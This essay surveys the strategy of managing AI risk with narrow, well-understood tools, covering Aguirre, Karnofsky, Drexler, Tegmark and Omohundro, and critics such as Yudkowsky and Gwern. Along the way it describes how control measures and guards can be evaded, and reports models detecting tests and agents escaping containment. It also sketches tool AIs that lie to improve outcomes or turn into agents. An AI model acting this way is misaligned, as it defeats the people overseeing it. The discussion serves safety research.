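# Managing the risks of powerful AI with narrow, well-understood tools

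## What the strategy proposes

This AI safety strategy proposes managing the dangers of general AI with narrow tools. Each tool does one kind of task, its builders understand how it works, and there is a known limit to the damage it can do if it fails. Some supporters want to use these tools instead of more powerful AI, while others want to use them to defend against it or control it.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good example of a narrow tool. A biologist gives it a protein's amino acid sequence, and it predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. It produces nothing else, so if it errs, the biologist has a wrong shape and may lose months in the laboratory before finding out. The AI agents that programmers now use can fail in many more ways. Such an agent is a language model with a command line, an internet connection and somebody's passwords, which takes a goal in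 plain English and works out the steps. An error could lead it to delete a file, make a payment, email the wrong person or attack a stranger's server, and nobody can list every possible error in advance.

### Narrow, understood and bounded

A *narrow system* is one built for a single task or a few closely related tasks. A *general-purpose system* can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody built it for. Legislators have their own definitions. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes much the same distinction. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that governments should forbid the most powerful systems while developers build tools instead. Some people have called language models narrow because developers first train them only to predict text. Aguirre responds that predicting text well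 takes so many abilities that the result is general. He therefore classifies a system by the range of tasks it can do once finished, however simple its training task looked.

An *agent* chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the word only for general-purpose systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight, but Aguirre also applies it to narrow systems, such as programs that play poker. *Tool AI*, by contrast, informs or serves a human who makes the decisions.

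A *malfunction* is behaviour that departs from what a system's makers intended, without anyone misusing the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes both ordinary unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that report's definition of loss of control: one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

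Under that definition, narrow systems cannot cause a loss of control, but only because the definition excludes them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) goes further and treats both loss of control and serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as risks of general-purpose AI alone. This is a rule for sorting legal provisions, and nobody tested it on AI systems. Aguirre would not accept it for weapons, since he thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own. He seems right, because one of the few things a narrow tool can do may be extremely harmful.

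A tool is *understood* if its builders can explain how it produces its outputs and when it fails. Its *risk is bounded* if someone can state an upper limit on how often it fails, or on how much harm a failure does, and give a reason to believe that limit. The strictest kind of reason is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the system meets its *specification* under stated assumptions. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and a program checks the proof line by line.

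"Narrow", "understood" and "bounded" are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. A program that plays Go better than any human is narrow, because it will never do anything but play Go. It is not understood, because its skill lies in a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, and its builders cannot tell from those numbers why it prefers a move or in which positions it will blunder. The harm from a malfunction is still bounded, because the program can only output moves on a board, and the worst result is a lost game.

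seL4 is a kernel, the innermost layer of an operating system, which shares out memory and processor time among programs. Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires, and they understand it about as well as anyone understands a piece of software. But a kernel can sit underneath almost any application, in a medical device or a drone, and the proof doesn't settle what people will run on it.

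A tool can also be narrow and well understood without any limit on the harm it could cause. For example, a trader might write ten lines of code that sell borrowed shares whenever a price starts to fall. The trader knows what every line does, but the possible loss is unlimited because it depends on how high other traders push the price afterwards.

### Where the three properties meet

Aguirre locates the danger using a different set of properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks "AGI" should stand for these three words instead of "artificial general intelligence". The examples below are his, from March 2025. GPT-4 and o3 are language models from OpenAI, and MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind.

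| Property | What counts as strong | Systems that have it | Systems that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carries out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Does tasks that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
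| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

He claims that the worst risks arise when all three properties are strong in one system. People have that combination, and he thinks no current machine fully does. A system is usually manageable if only one property is strong, but managing it takes serious effort if two are.

He proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of these properties. A system with one strong property needs no permission before training, though it may need a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. With two, the developer must register the training run and, before release, must show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level and submit to independent audits. With three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training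 starts, and the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk and provide an off-switch that no one can remove. He also proposes a cap on computation for all systems, set at 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^20 per second for running it, which would stay in place until governments jointly agree to lift it.

The scheme has drawn interest beyond campaigners. Researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and they reprinted Aguirre's diagram in the list they published that July. They add their own examples, such as a robotic lawn mower, which has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outdrives every human would have autonomy and intelligence, but they see a negligible risk of losing control of it because it could do little besides drive. They also propose research based on the scheme, including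 confining agents so that they can affect less of the world, removing dangerous knowledge from models to make them less general, and giving easy jobs to weaker systems. They concede that such methods are not always reliable, or competitive in practice.

More than a hundred people contributed to that list, and their agreement makes the scheme a common vocabulary, but it is not a measurement. Nobody has plotted accidents against the three axes and found that they cluster in the middle. Some placements are also debatable. For example, the scheme classes MuZero as general, although each trained copy plays only one game. Aguirre points to a more important weakness, which is that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. He doubts that it is easy to build a very general, very capable system that nobody could turn into an agent. If he is right, a system's position on the diagram describes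 it only as it is today, and someone with modest skill may be able to change that position.

### A number and a reason to believe it

Where a system does act on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. He wants this guarantee to include a probability and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other dangerous industries already do this when they compute a mean time between failures or an expected number of accidents and publish the support for their figure.

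A tool's risk is bounded only if there are limits on both how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. If a tool fails with probability at most *p* per use, and each failure does harm of at most *H*, then the expected harm over *n* uses is at most *n* × *p* × *H*. A tool that fails at most once in 100,000 uses could still fail ten times a day on average if it is used a million times a day. Ten wrong protein shapes a day is a nuisance, but no one can give a maximum harm per failure for an agent that has somebody's passwords.

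Long chains of action also make the failure rate harder to keep down. Aguirre gives the example of a task with twenty steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54).

One of the devices in his essay shows what a good guarantee looks like. He wants AI chips to reveal where they are, so that governments can enforce agreements about them. A station sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the station times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes a time *t* means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts it within 150 kilometres. Slow cables or electronics can only mean that the chip is nearer than the limit. The tool is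 narrow and well understood, and the distance limit follows from physics and the explicit assumption that nobody has extracted the key. The tool is meant only to locate the chip, and it gives no information about what the chip is computing.

For software, Aguirre hopes to use formal verification. A developer would write a program with some definite property, for example that a human can shut it down, and prove that the property holds. He says people can do this now for quite short programs and simple properties. He expects AI to make proofs practical for much larger programs, perhaps even for AI systems, and calls the plan very ambitious.

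### Three jobs for narrow tools

People who recommend narrow tools may intend them for any of three jobs, and evidence that tools can do one job may be only weak evidence that they can do another.

The most ambitious role for tools is to replace general AI, so that humanity gets the benefits without building the dangerous systems. Aguirre thinks it would lose surprisingly little, because we already have physicists and they need better instruments. He notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He accepts that some cures would come later and that this would be a real loss.

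Replacement can work only if tools deliver most of what people want from general AI and everyone able to build general AI refrains. Aguirre's plan needs the caps on computation to meet the second condition. The jobs that matter must also have good enough narrow tools. These may be hard to build even for a job that looks like one task, such as driving. Aguirre observes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive as reliably as safety demands.

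His category of "tools" is broader than the strict strategy allows. He includes general-purpose AI of roughly human ability, provided that people keep guaranteed control of it. He also includes *composite systems*, which developers assemble from several components. He allows the whole system to be highly general and highly capable as long as no single component comes close. A strict supporter has to ask whether combining narrow tools could produce the kind of powerful, general AI the strategy is meant to avoid.

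A more modest job is to *harden* the world, so that a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, finds less to break. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web edition of Aguirre's chapter on tools, lists projects he would like governments to fund, including a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form. Hardening does not require anyone to stop building anything. But for it to work, defenders have to close gaps faster than attackers with general-purpose AI can find them, and the owners of old systems have to install the repairs. Hardening also works only against harms that a tool can block. Even if a proof rules out a class of break-in, an employee may still believe a persuasive lie.

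Aguirre wants AI tools to do the rewriting in the software project, but a language model that rewrites code is itself a general-purpose system. Engineers who accept the model's code because the model is usually good are relying on general AI. If they instead accept code only after a small proof-checking program has passed it, they are relying on the checker, which is narrow and understood.

The remaining job is to *restrict* powerful systems or check what they do, and a tool that does this is a *guard*. The chip locator could serve as part of one. Aguirre also proposes chips that run only a set amount of computation before they need fresh permission, so that a government can switch off a model by withholding permission. Much of a guard's appeal is that it does not have to match the abilities of the system it watches. But it must cover every route by which the system could do harm, and it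 must hold against a system that may be better than the guard's designers at finding a way around it. Its specification must also name the right things. A filter that blocks a list of forbidden addresses may work exactly as specified and still fail to prevent harm, because an agent can send the data to an address that nobody thought to list.

By late 2026 this has become hard to put off. The researchers who met in Singapore report that some leading models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the most common way of getting a number unreliable. They estimate that the models anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on a few companies may not be effective for long. They also say that developers have begun using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and over the summer agents under test escaped the environments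 meant to contain them. The same researchers judge that current methods of proof and quantitative verification cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. A government that asked for Aguirre's number today could get a credible one for a short program with a simple property, but not for one of those systems.

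## The case for relying on tools that are understood

People who favour narrow tools think they know why a short program can carry a credible failure rate and a large language model cannot. Their argument has three premises:

1. If people know the mechanism by which a tool works, they can list the ways it can fail.
2. If the tool can do only a few things, each of those failures does limited harm.
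3. If the tool has no goals of its own, it does not work against its users.

Anyone who accepts all three premises can put an upper bound on the risk. The list identifies the possible failures, and the narrow range determines the most harm each can do. The lack of goals makes tests informative, because a tool without goals has no reason to behave well during tests and badly afterwards. But each premise is true of some tools and false of others, and most supporters rely on only one or two of them.

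### From a known mechanism to a list of failures

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact, which turns the heating off. Anyone who knows this can list most of what could go wrong inside it, such as the strip losing its spring or the contact corroding or welding shut. But if the thermostat is mounted above a radiator, the house can stay cold even though every part works, and nobody would find that problem by studying the mechanism alone.

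*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) bases an objection on failures of this kind. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering pioneered by Nancy Leveson. It distinguishes the reliability of a component from the safety of the whole system, which includes the operators, their instructions and the setting. Accidents can happen even when every component works. Unreliable components can also be used safely. Aviation weather forecasts, for example, are sometimes wrong, but crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe's example of a reliable component that does harm is accurate facial recognition used by someone who wants to marginalise a group. That is misuse, so it is less relevant to malfunctions than the thermostat example.

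Dobbe also borrows the idea of the "curse of flexibility" from Leveson. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so it tends to grow beyond what people can understand. The worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do, or what it should never do. Somebody must therefore understand a tool's purpose and surroundings as well as its mechanism. This is easier with a narrow tool because it has fewer uses to think through.

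People can also learn how a tool fails by counting its errors, while knowing little about its mechanism. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes how this works in policing. The developer of a narrow tool, such as one that judges whether two photographs show the same face, has to define a correct answer and collect labelled examples before training it. The developer can then calculate an error rate, break it down by ethnicity, gender or age, and vary the inputs to see which ones change the output, all without reading the model's internal numbers. A weakness that one police force finds is a warning to the others, because they all use the tool for the same task.

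Test results, though, are evidence only about the kinds of case tested. Someone who knows why a thermostat works can predict what it will do at a temperature nobody has tried. A face matcher that does well on passport photographs may do badly on blurred street footage, and nobody could tell this from its test score. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks accept that the record of narrow AI in criminal justice rules out any guarantee of safety.

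### From a narrow range to limited harm

A tool that predicts reoffending can output only a score, but a judge may keep someone in prison because of it, so the harm of a wrong score depends on how people use it. Relins and Birks make the same point about summaries written by language models. A supervisor may use a summary of an incident report to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection, even though summarizing seems clerical. To limit the harm a tool can do, people must therefore limit how they use its outputs as well as what it can output.

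Automation can also expose many people to the same flaw at once, which matters even when the average harm is low. If a tool is used a million times a day and fails ten times on average, it may give about ten wrong answers every day. But if a single fault makes every copy fail together, the same average means no failures on most days and, about once in 274 years, a day when a million people get a wrong answer. The average alone doesn't show how many people could be affected at once, which is what an insurer or a government would most want to know.

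### A tool without goals

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument that a tool without goals will not act against its users. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, which wanted to build "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals would fit human interests. His objection, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that a powerful AI did not have to be an agent.

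Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool AI is Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program is not designed to increase any quantity in the world, so tricking the driver would serve no goal.

In Karnofsky's general account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool shows the user *A*, its probable results, and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step after it, they can write "display" where an agent has "execute". He thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. He also suspected that intelligence always involves scoring options before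 acting on them, though he was not highly confident.

He contrasted his tool with an "Oracle AI", a machine with goals that people confine and question. The confinement has to work against a machine that opposes it. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

Karnofsky's idea of a tool includes a generally intelligent machine running in tool mode, which could even help researchers work out how to make agents safe. He expected people to be able to inspect its reasoning, as they can with a route planner. A language model's explanation, however, is another output of the same opaque system. Relins and Birks cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' step-by-step reasons often left out the factors that had determined the answer. They also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues,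 with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Both results can occur in a model that has no goals of its own. A lack of goals removes one cause of misleading answers, but developers can introduce another by tuning a model to please or persuade.

Karnofsky had already met three objections:

- **Self-improvement.** Some people thought that an AI able to improve itself would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, after which the process would stop and leave a better tool.
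- **Data collection.** Others thought that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could take its data as given and print a request for more, with reasons.
- **The race for power.** Still others expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this called for security measures to stop them.

His answer about the race concedes that tool AI protects people from the system they chose to build but does nothing about a system that someone else builds. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called the idea a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". People still disagree about whether such a tool would stay a tool.

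### Limiting what a system knows

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed a worse situation, in which AI systems were already opaque and about to improve themselves rapidly, companies would use them anyway, and nobody had solved the problem of controlling them. He reasoned that even if people cannot read what a system contains, they can still control what goes into it.

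Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, begins with a measure called minimum description length, which is roughly the size of the shortest complete description of a system. His procedure runs as follows:

1. Developers take an AI that can rewrite AI systems and give it an unusual target: make a system as small as possible that can still learn. In symbols, it looks for the system *S* with the smallest description length *L*(*S*) among those that pass a broad set of tests after suitable teaching.
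2. The compression squeezes out facts. Vocabulary and history take up space, and a good learner can pick them up again when it needs them. It cannot guess them, because no amount of intelligence produces a Chinese dictionary without some exposure to Chinese. Detailed plans for acting in the world should go for the same reason.
3. Developers copy the small learner and teach each copy one specialism from material they have audited. Drexler suggests theorem proving, computer architecture and the design of hypersonic aircraft.
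4. They compress each specialist again, so that it keeps only what its job requires. This can also remove its ability to learn.
5. They start every task from the same saved copy, so that nothing from one job carries over to the next.

Tools this narrow each solve only part of a problem, so Drexler would combine them. In his engineering example, the user talks to a chat-and-sketch program that can interpret the language of engineering but does none of the design work. Another component turns the conversation into a formal physical description of the task. Others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator adds the good ones to a catalogue. The system accumulates designs even though its components can start each job afresh.

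This gives people a reason to believe that a tool is limited even if they don't understand how it works. An aircraft-design system that has received no information about politics, and has no way to infer it, cannot make detailed political plans. Ruling out inference is the difficult part. Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could work out from samples of everyday knowledge, and that the tasks themselves may carry information about the world. The plan also needs an AI that will do the compressing honestly. If developers doubt that it will, he proposes that they restart from an earlier saved version.

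He also says that these techniques "cannot ensure safety" in themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with practically unlimited abilities. The paper is a write-up of a talk and reports no experiments, so it is best read as a list of controls to try.

### Many services in place of one agent

By 2019 Drexler had dropped the idea that each component should know little. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses translation as its main example. A translator would do better work if it knew a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be only to take in one text and put out another. On this view, the narrow task keeps the translator safe, however broad its knowledge.

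Together, such services would do everything people want from general AI. AI research is made up of tasks that developers can automate one by one, and one of the resulting services will build new services. When a customer wants something that no existing service provides, some components interpret the request and suggest a design, and others build and test the new service. The collection as a whole is then general. The translator does not contain the machinery that built it, and it stays fixed after release, so people can test the same thing that customers will use.

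Drexler thinks this arrangement allows checks that a single self-modifying agent would not, such as having one service propose a plan and a competing service criticise it. He argues that developers can easily prevent collusion, since a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes. Developers do not need to understand the components' inner workings, because they control the components from outside, through the information they receive, their size, what they retain between tasks and what their training rewards.

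He meant this both as a description of where AI was going and as advice. The description has not held up well. Relins and Birks report that public services are adopting single models that can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort referrals, with each new use requiring only a new prompt. The same general-purpose model does all these tasks, though from outside it may look like a set of services. The advice could still be good even though the industry did not follow it.

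Drexler identifies several dangers in his own model. There is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that exchange outputs may begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it, and services that can build anything could also build a dangerous agent. Someone would have to monitor the whole collection, and testing each service separately would not be enough.

### Checking the work of an AI that nobody trusts

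In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose putting a small, well-understood proof checker between a powerful AI and the world. The AI itself could remain opaque, or even hostile. Their proposal depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check.

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. With two symbols, there are 2^*n* strings of length *n*, so blind search soon becomes hopeless. For *n* = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates. An AI that is good at guessing intermediate steps helps so much because splitting the problem into two halves of length 50 leaves about 2.3 × 10^15. Checking a proof takes no guessing, since a program reads it once, in time proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics.

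They combine this with proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's work in the 1990s. People write the specification, with help from AI. An AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Secure hardware runs the program only if the proof passes the checker.

An insulin pump's specification might forbid it to deliver more than a set dose in any hour. If an AI submits a program with a hidden instruction to deliver ten times that dose on a certain date, no valid proof that the program meets the specification can exist. A correct checker will therefore reject any proof the AI sends, however clever the AI is and whatever its reasons for writing the code. An AI that usually fails to produce a valid proof does no harm either, because the checker rejects those programs.

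Tegmark and Omohundro say that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. Nobody has to follow the proof itself, which may be far too long to read. People also do not need to trust the AI's honesty or skill, or tests that the AI may recognise as tests.

But the pump could satisfy its specification by delivering no insulin at all, so the patient could die even though the proof was valid. An untrusted AI could submit the worst program the specification allows, so the specification has to withstand deliberate attempts to exploit it. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password.

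Users also have to trust the hardware. In one chip attack, a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a back door. A bug in the checker would be just as bad, though at 300 lines the checker is short enough for several people to read closely. Sensors can also be wrong, and a pump that acts on a false glucose reading may injure someone even if its software works as specified.

Proofs about physical devices also depend on a model of the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and notes that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. New physics is unlikely to undermine a proof about an insulin pump. The model is more likely to omit a well-known hazard, such as an air bubble in the tube.

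Two parts of the plan are more speculative than the checker. First, Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful software in use would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to prove things about. Other AI systems would extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Second, the protection works only if powerful hardware blocks uncertified programs, and Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard for this. Without one, the checker, like Karnofsky's tool, protects only the people who choose to use it.

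They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way for it to fail, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find. This holds in principle for a machine with finitely many states, but a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find in practice, so the checker will also reject some safe programs. Rejecting them makes the approach less useful, probably most of all for the most complicated programs.

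### Preferring a narrow tool where one will do

Relins and Birks propose a purchasing rule they call technological parsimony. Under this rule, a public service should choose a narrow tool over a general-purpose model if the tool can deal with the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. If no such tool is viable, the service should say so in writing before it uses a general-purpose model.

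Proponents of narrow tools think the work of building one helps make it safer, because developers have to define the task and measure the errors before they have anything to sell. An organisation can deploy a general-purpose model without doing either. Proponents would also treat a whole system as general-purpose, however it is packaged, if a general-purpose model performs any step, such as extracting names and dates from a statement for a later program to use.

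Proponents also argue that human review works better with narrow tools. An officer who receives a risk score can add information the tool lacked and then decide, but can verify a fluent three-page analysis only by redoing the work the model was supposed to save. This gives some support to the older idea of tool AI, since it suggests that people stay in charge more easily when a tool gives them one input to a decision than when it writes out the reasoning for them.

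Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion from accident research. He thinks that in many safety-critical settings it may make more sense to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models that engineers can fit into a safe overall system. Neither paper compares a narrow tool with a general-purpose model on the same job, so their arguments rely on how the two kinds of system are built and on the research they cite.

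Relins and Birks admit that there will often be no viable narrow tool. The training data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. The rule on its own would allow a general-purpose model in these cases, but they also want police forces to pause using such models in operations until researchers can evaluate them on specific police tasks. For now, a force without a narrow tool would have to keep doing the work by hand, and police officers already spend a substantial part of their time on paperwork.

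## Whether tools that limited could be enough

Critics of narrow tools can accept that a route planner or a protein-folding program is safe, but they doubt that such limited tools can do the work people want from general AI, or protect anyone from the people who build general AI anyway. They often start by pointing out that a government that fears somebody else's AI has no fallback if it lacks a suitable tool, whereas a police force can keep doing its paperwork by hand.

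### What a good planner has to contain

Karnofsky expected a tool to be safer than an agent because its program ends by displaying a plan rather than executing it. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky answered that the two programs would be far more alike internally than they appear. Each needs a model of the world, a way to work out what the user wants, and a way to choose among plans. Any of these can go wrong, whether the program displays the plan or executes it.

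Karnofsky's sketch had the tool score every possible action. Real planners cannot try everything, and Yudkowsky used route planning to explain what they do instead. To find the fastest route, a standard method called A* adds the time taken so far on each partly finished route *n*, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the time remaining, *h*(*n*), and extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it selects is the fastest. A faster version of A* ranks routes by *g*(*n*) + *w* × *h*(*n*), with a weight *w* above 1, and finds a route that takes at most *w* times as long as the fastest. With a weight of 1.5, a driver whose best route takes 40 minutes will get one that takes no more than an hour, if the map is right.

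Supporters of narrow tools want limits of this kind. But this one depends on a good estimate of the remaining distance, and many hard problems lack one. Nobody has a perfect way to measure how far apart two positions of a Rubik's Cube are. By Yudkowsky's account, people needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that beats people at such problems would have to do original research and write new code, as they did.

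A commenter under the reply explained that this is worrying because a system that generates ideas and writes programs for its own internal experiments is much more effective than a chess program with a fixed search, and potentially much riskier. The independent writer Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that a clever enough planner also plans how to plan. In doing so, it may find that gaining resources or avoiding interruption helps with almost any task, and some internal process may act on that before a person has seen any plan.

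Displaying the plan is also harder than it sounds. Someone who asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move could get only a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky's other example was a DNA sequence that supposedly makes a cancer-curing protein, when people could not even confirm how the protein would fold. (AlphaFold can now predict the fold, so a narrow tool can help check that part of the answer.)

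Users who tire of taking answers on faith might tell the planner to prefer plans that people understand. The planner's score then depends on how people react to what it tells them. One commenter imagined a patient who asks such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the tool on how good the outcome is, instead of on accuracy, would reward it for telling lies that improve the outcome.

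Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more precise proposal. He took AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, and imagined a workable approximation of it. The program would compute the best policy and print it with a fixed routine that maximises nothing. A second fixed routine would answer questions about the policy's effects, and the program would have no code for carrying out the policy. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policies looked safe, and then carry them out by other means. He thought such experiments would teach more than theory worked out in advance.

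Yudkowsky replied that the main problem was the first step, computing the best policy. AIXI predicts its next sensory input by combining an enormous number of programs, and its users don't know what anything inside those programs represents. It can score a policy by what its sensors will register, but not by what happens in the world outside them. He was less certain about the printing routine. He thought people might be able to build a planner whose reasoning they could read, even if no part of it worked out what they would understand, but that this would be hard at best.

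These problems are serious for a generally intelligent planner, which is what Karnofsky wanted, but much smaller for narrow tools. To rule out narrow tools as well, Yudkowsky would have to show that a program like Google Maps contains a dangerous search, and he doesn't try to. He says only that tool AI is not the obvious answer and would need the same specialists as any other design. A* follows a fixed rule on a fixed map and cannot invent a better method. If we stay with such tools, people must do the inventing, as they did with the cube.

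### Why people keep turning tools into agents

Karnofsky also thought that software naturally makes suggestions for people to consider. Yudkowsky pointed out that people notice the few programs that offer suggestions, but most software acts without human approval. For example, computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Gwern gives an economic reason for this. By Amdahl's law, if a human check takes up a fraction *f* of the time a process needs, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed this way. The human share also grows as the AI gets faster. If a program runs for an hour and a person takes a minute to approve the result, the person accounts for less than 2% of the total time. If the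 program needs only a second, the person accounts for 98%, which creates a strong incentive to drop the check.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by picking among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a human decision to keep a tool safe, because people who only follow advice gradually lose the skill to check it.

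Gwern's more original claim is that agents are also better at learning. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and what experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Even a small amount of choice can help a lot. Jobs that join the shorter of two randomly picked queues have a far shorter worst-case wait than jobs that join one queue at random, and checking three or more queues adds little.

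He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it can do anything a tool can. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof holds if "good" means performance on the task. By that measure, though, an agent that does the task slightly better and causes harm that nobody scored would still count as the better system.

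Some of his examples also use the idea of an action loosely. He says a network makes a choice when it concentrates on the most informative part of a photograph. It does, but that choice gives the network no way to affect anything beyond the photograph. A tool can therefore gain much of the advantage in learning without acting on the outside world.

Gwern's economic forecast has held up better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. But the forecast is about what people choose when nothing prevents them, and Gwern lists regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow or stop the change. If the law makes every trading firm keep a human check, no firm loses business to a rival by keeping it. This works only where the same law binds all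 the competitors, which is not the case for armed forces. Gwern notes that US officials insisted they would never use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

Stuart Armstrong gave a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose somebody asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The conversion might be a side effect, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

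One reader objected that a tool told to do a task and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan that makes the tool an agent, and still stop as instructed. He accepted that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

Another reader pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells, which is more useful to supporters of narrow tools. Its plans consist of roads, so none of them could alter the program. Armstrong's argument requires a tool whose possible plans include changes to itself, and making a tool narrow can exclude those plans. But narrowness doesn't constrain the tool's owners. A third reader asked how anyone would stop them from making it a little more like an agent each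 time it seemed a good idea.

### Stopping other people from building something worse

Karnofsky conceded that a tool doesn't protect anyone from a system that someone else builds. In 2022 Yudkowsky made this central to his case against weak but safe AI. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Making something safe but weak, such as a sponge, wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from building a dangerous AI six months later. He concluded that somebody has to carry out a *pivotal act*, one large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that kills everybody.

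His standard example is an AI that uses tiny machines to destroy every graphics processor in the world. He offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power the job would need, not as a recommendation. A system that could do it could also do terrible damage if its goals were wrong. He said he would accept a powerful system that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

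To prove Yudkowsky wrong, somebody would have to name an act that meets three conditions. A system weak enough to be safe even with bad goals must be able to do it. The act must prevent anyone else from building a world-destroying AI a year later. And people must need the AI to do it, because otherwise they could do it today. Yudkowsky says no such act exists. His evidence is that people have looked for one without success and that he sees no reason why there should be one. His claim is a fair challenge, but he hasn't proved it.

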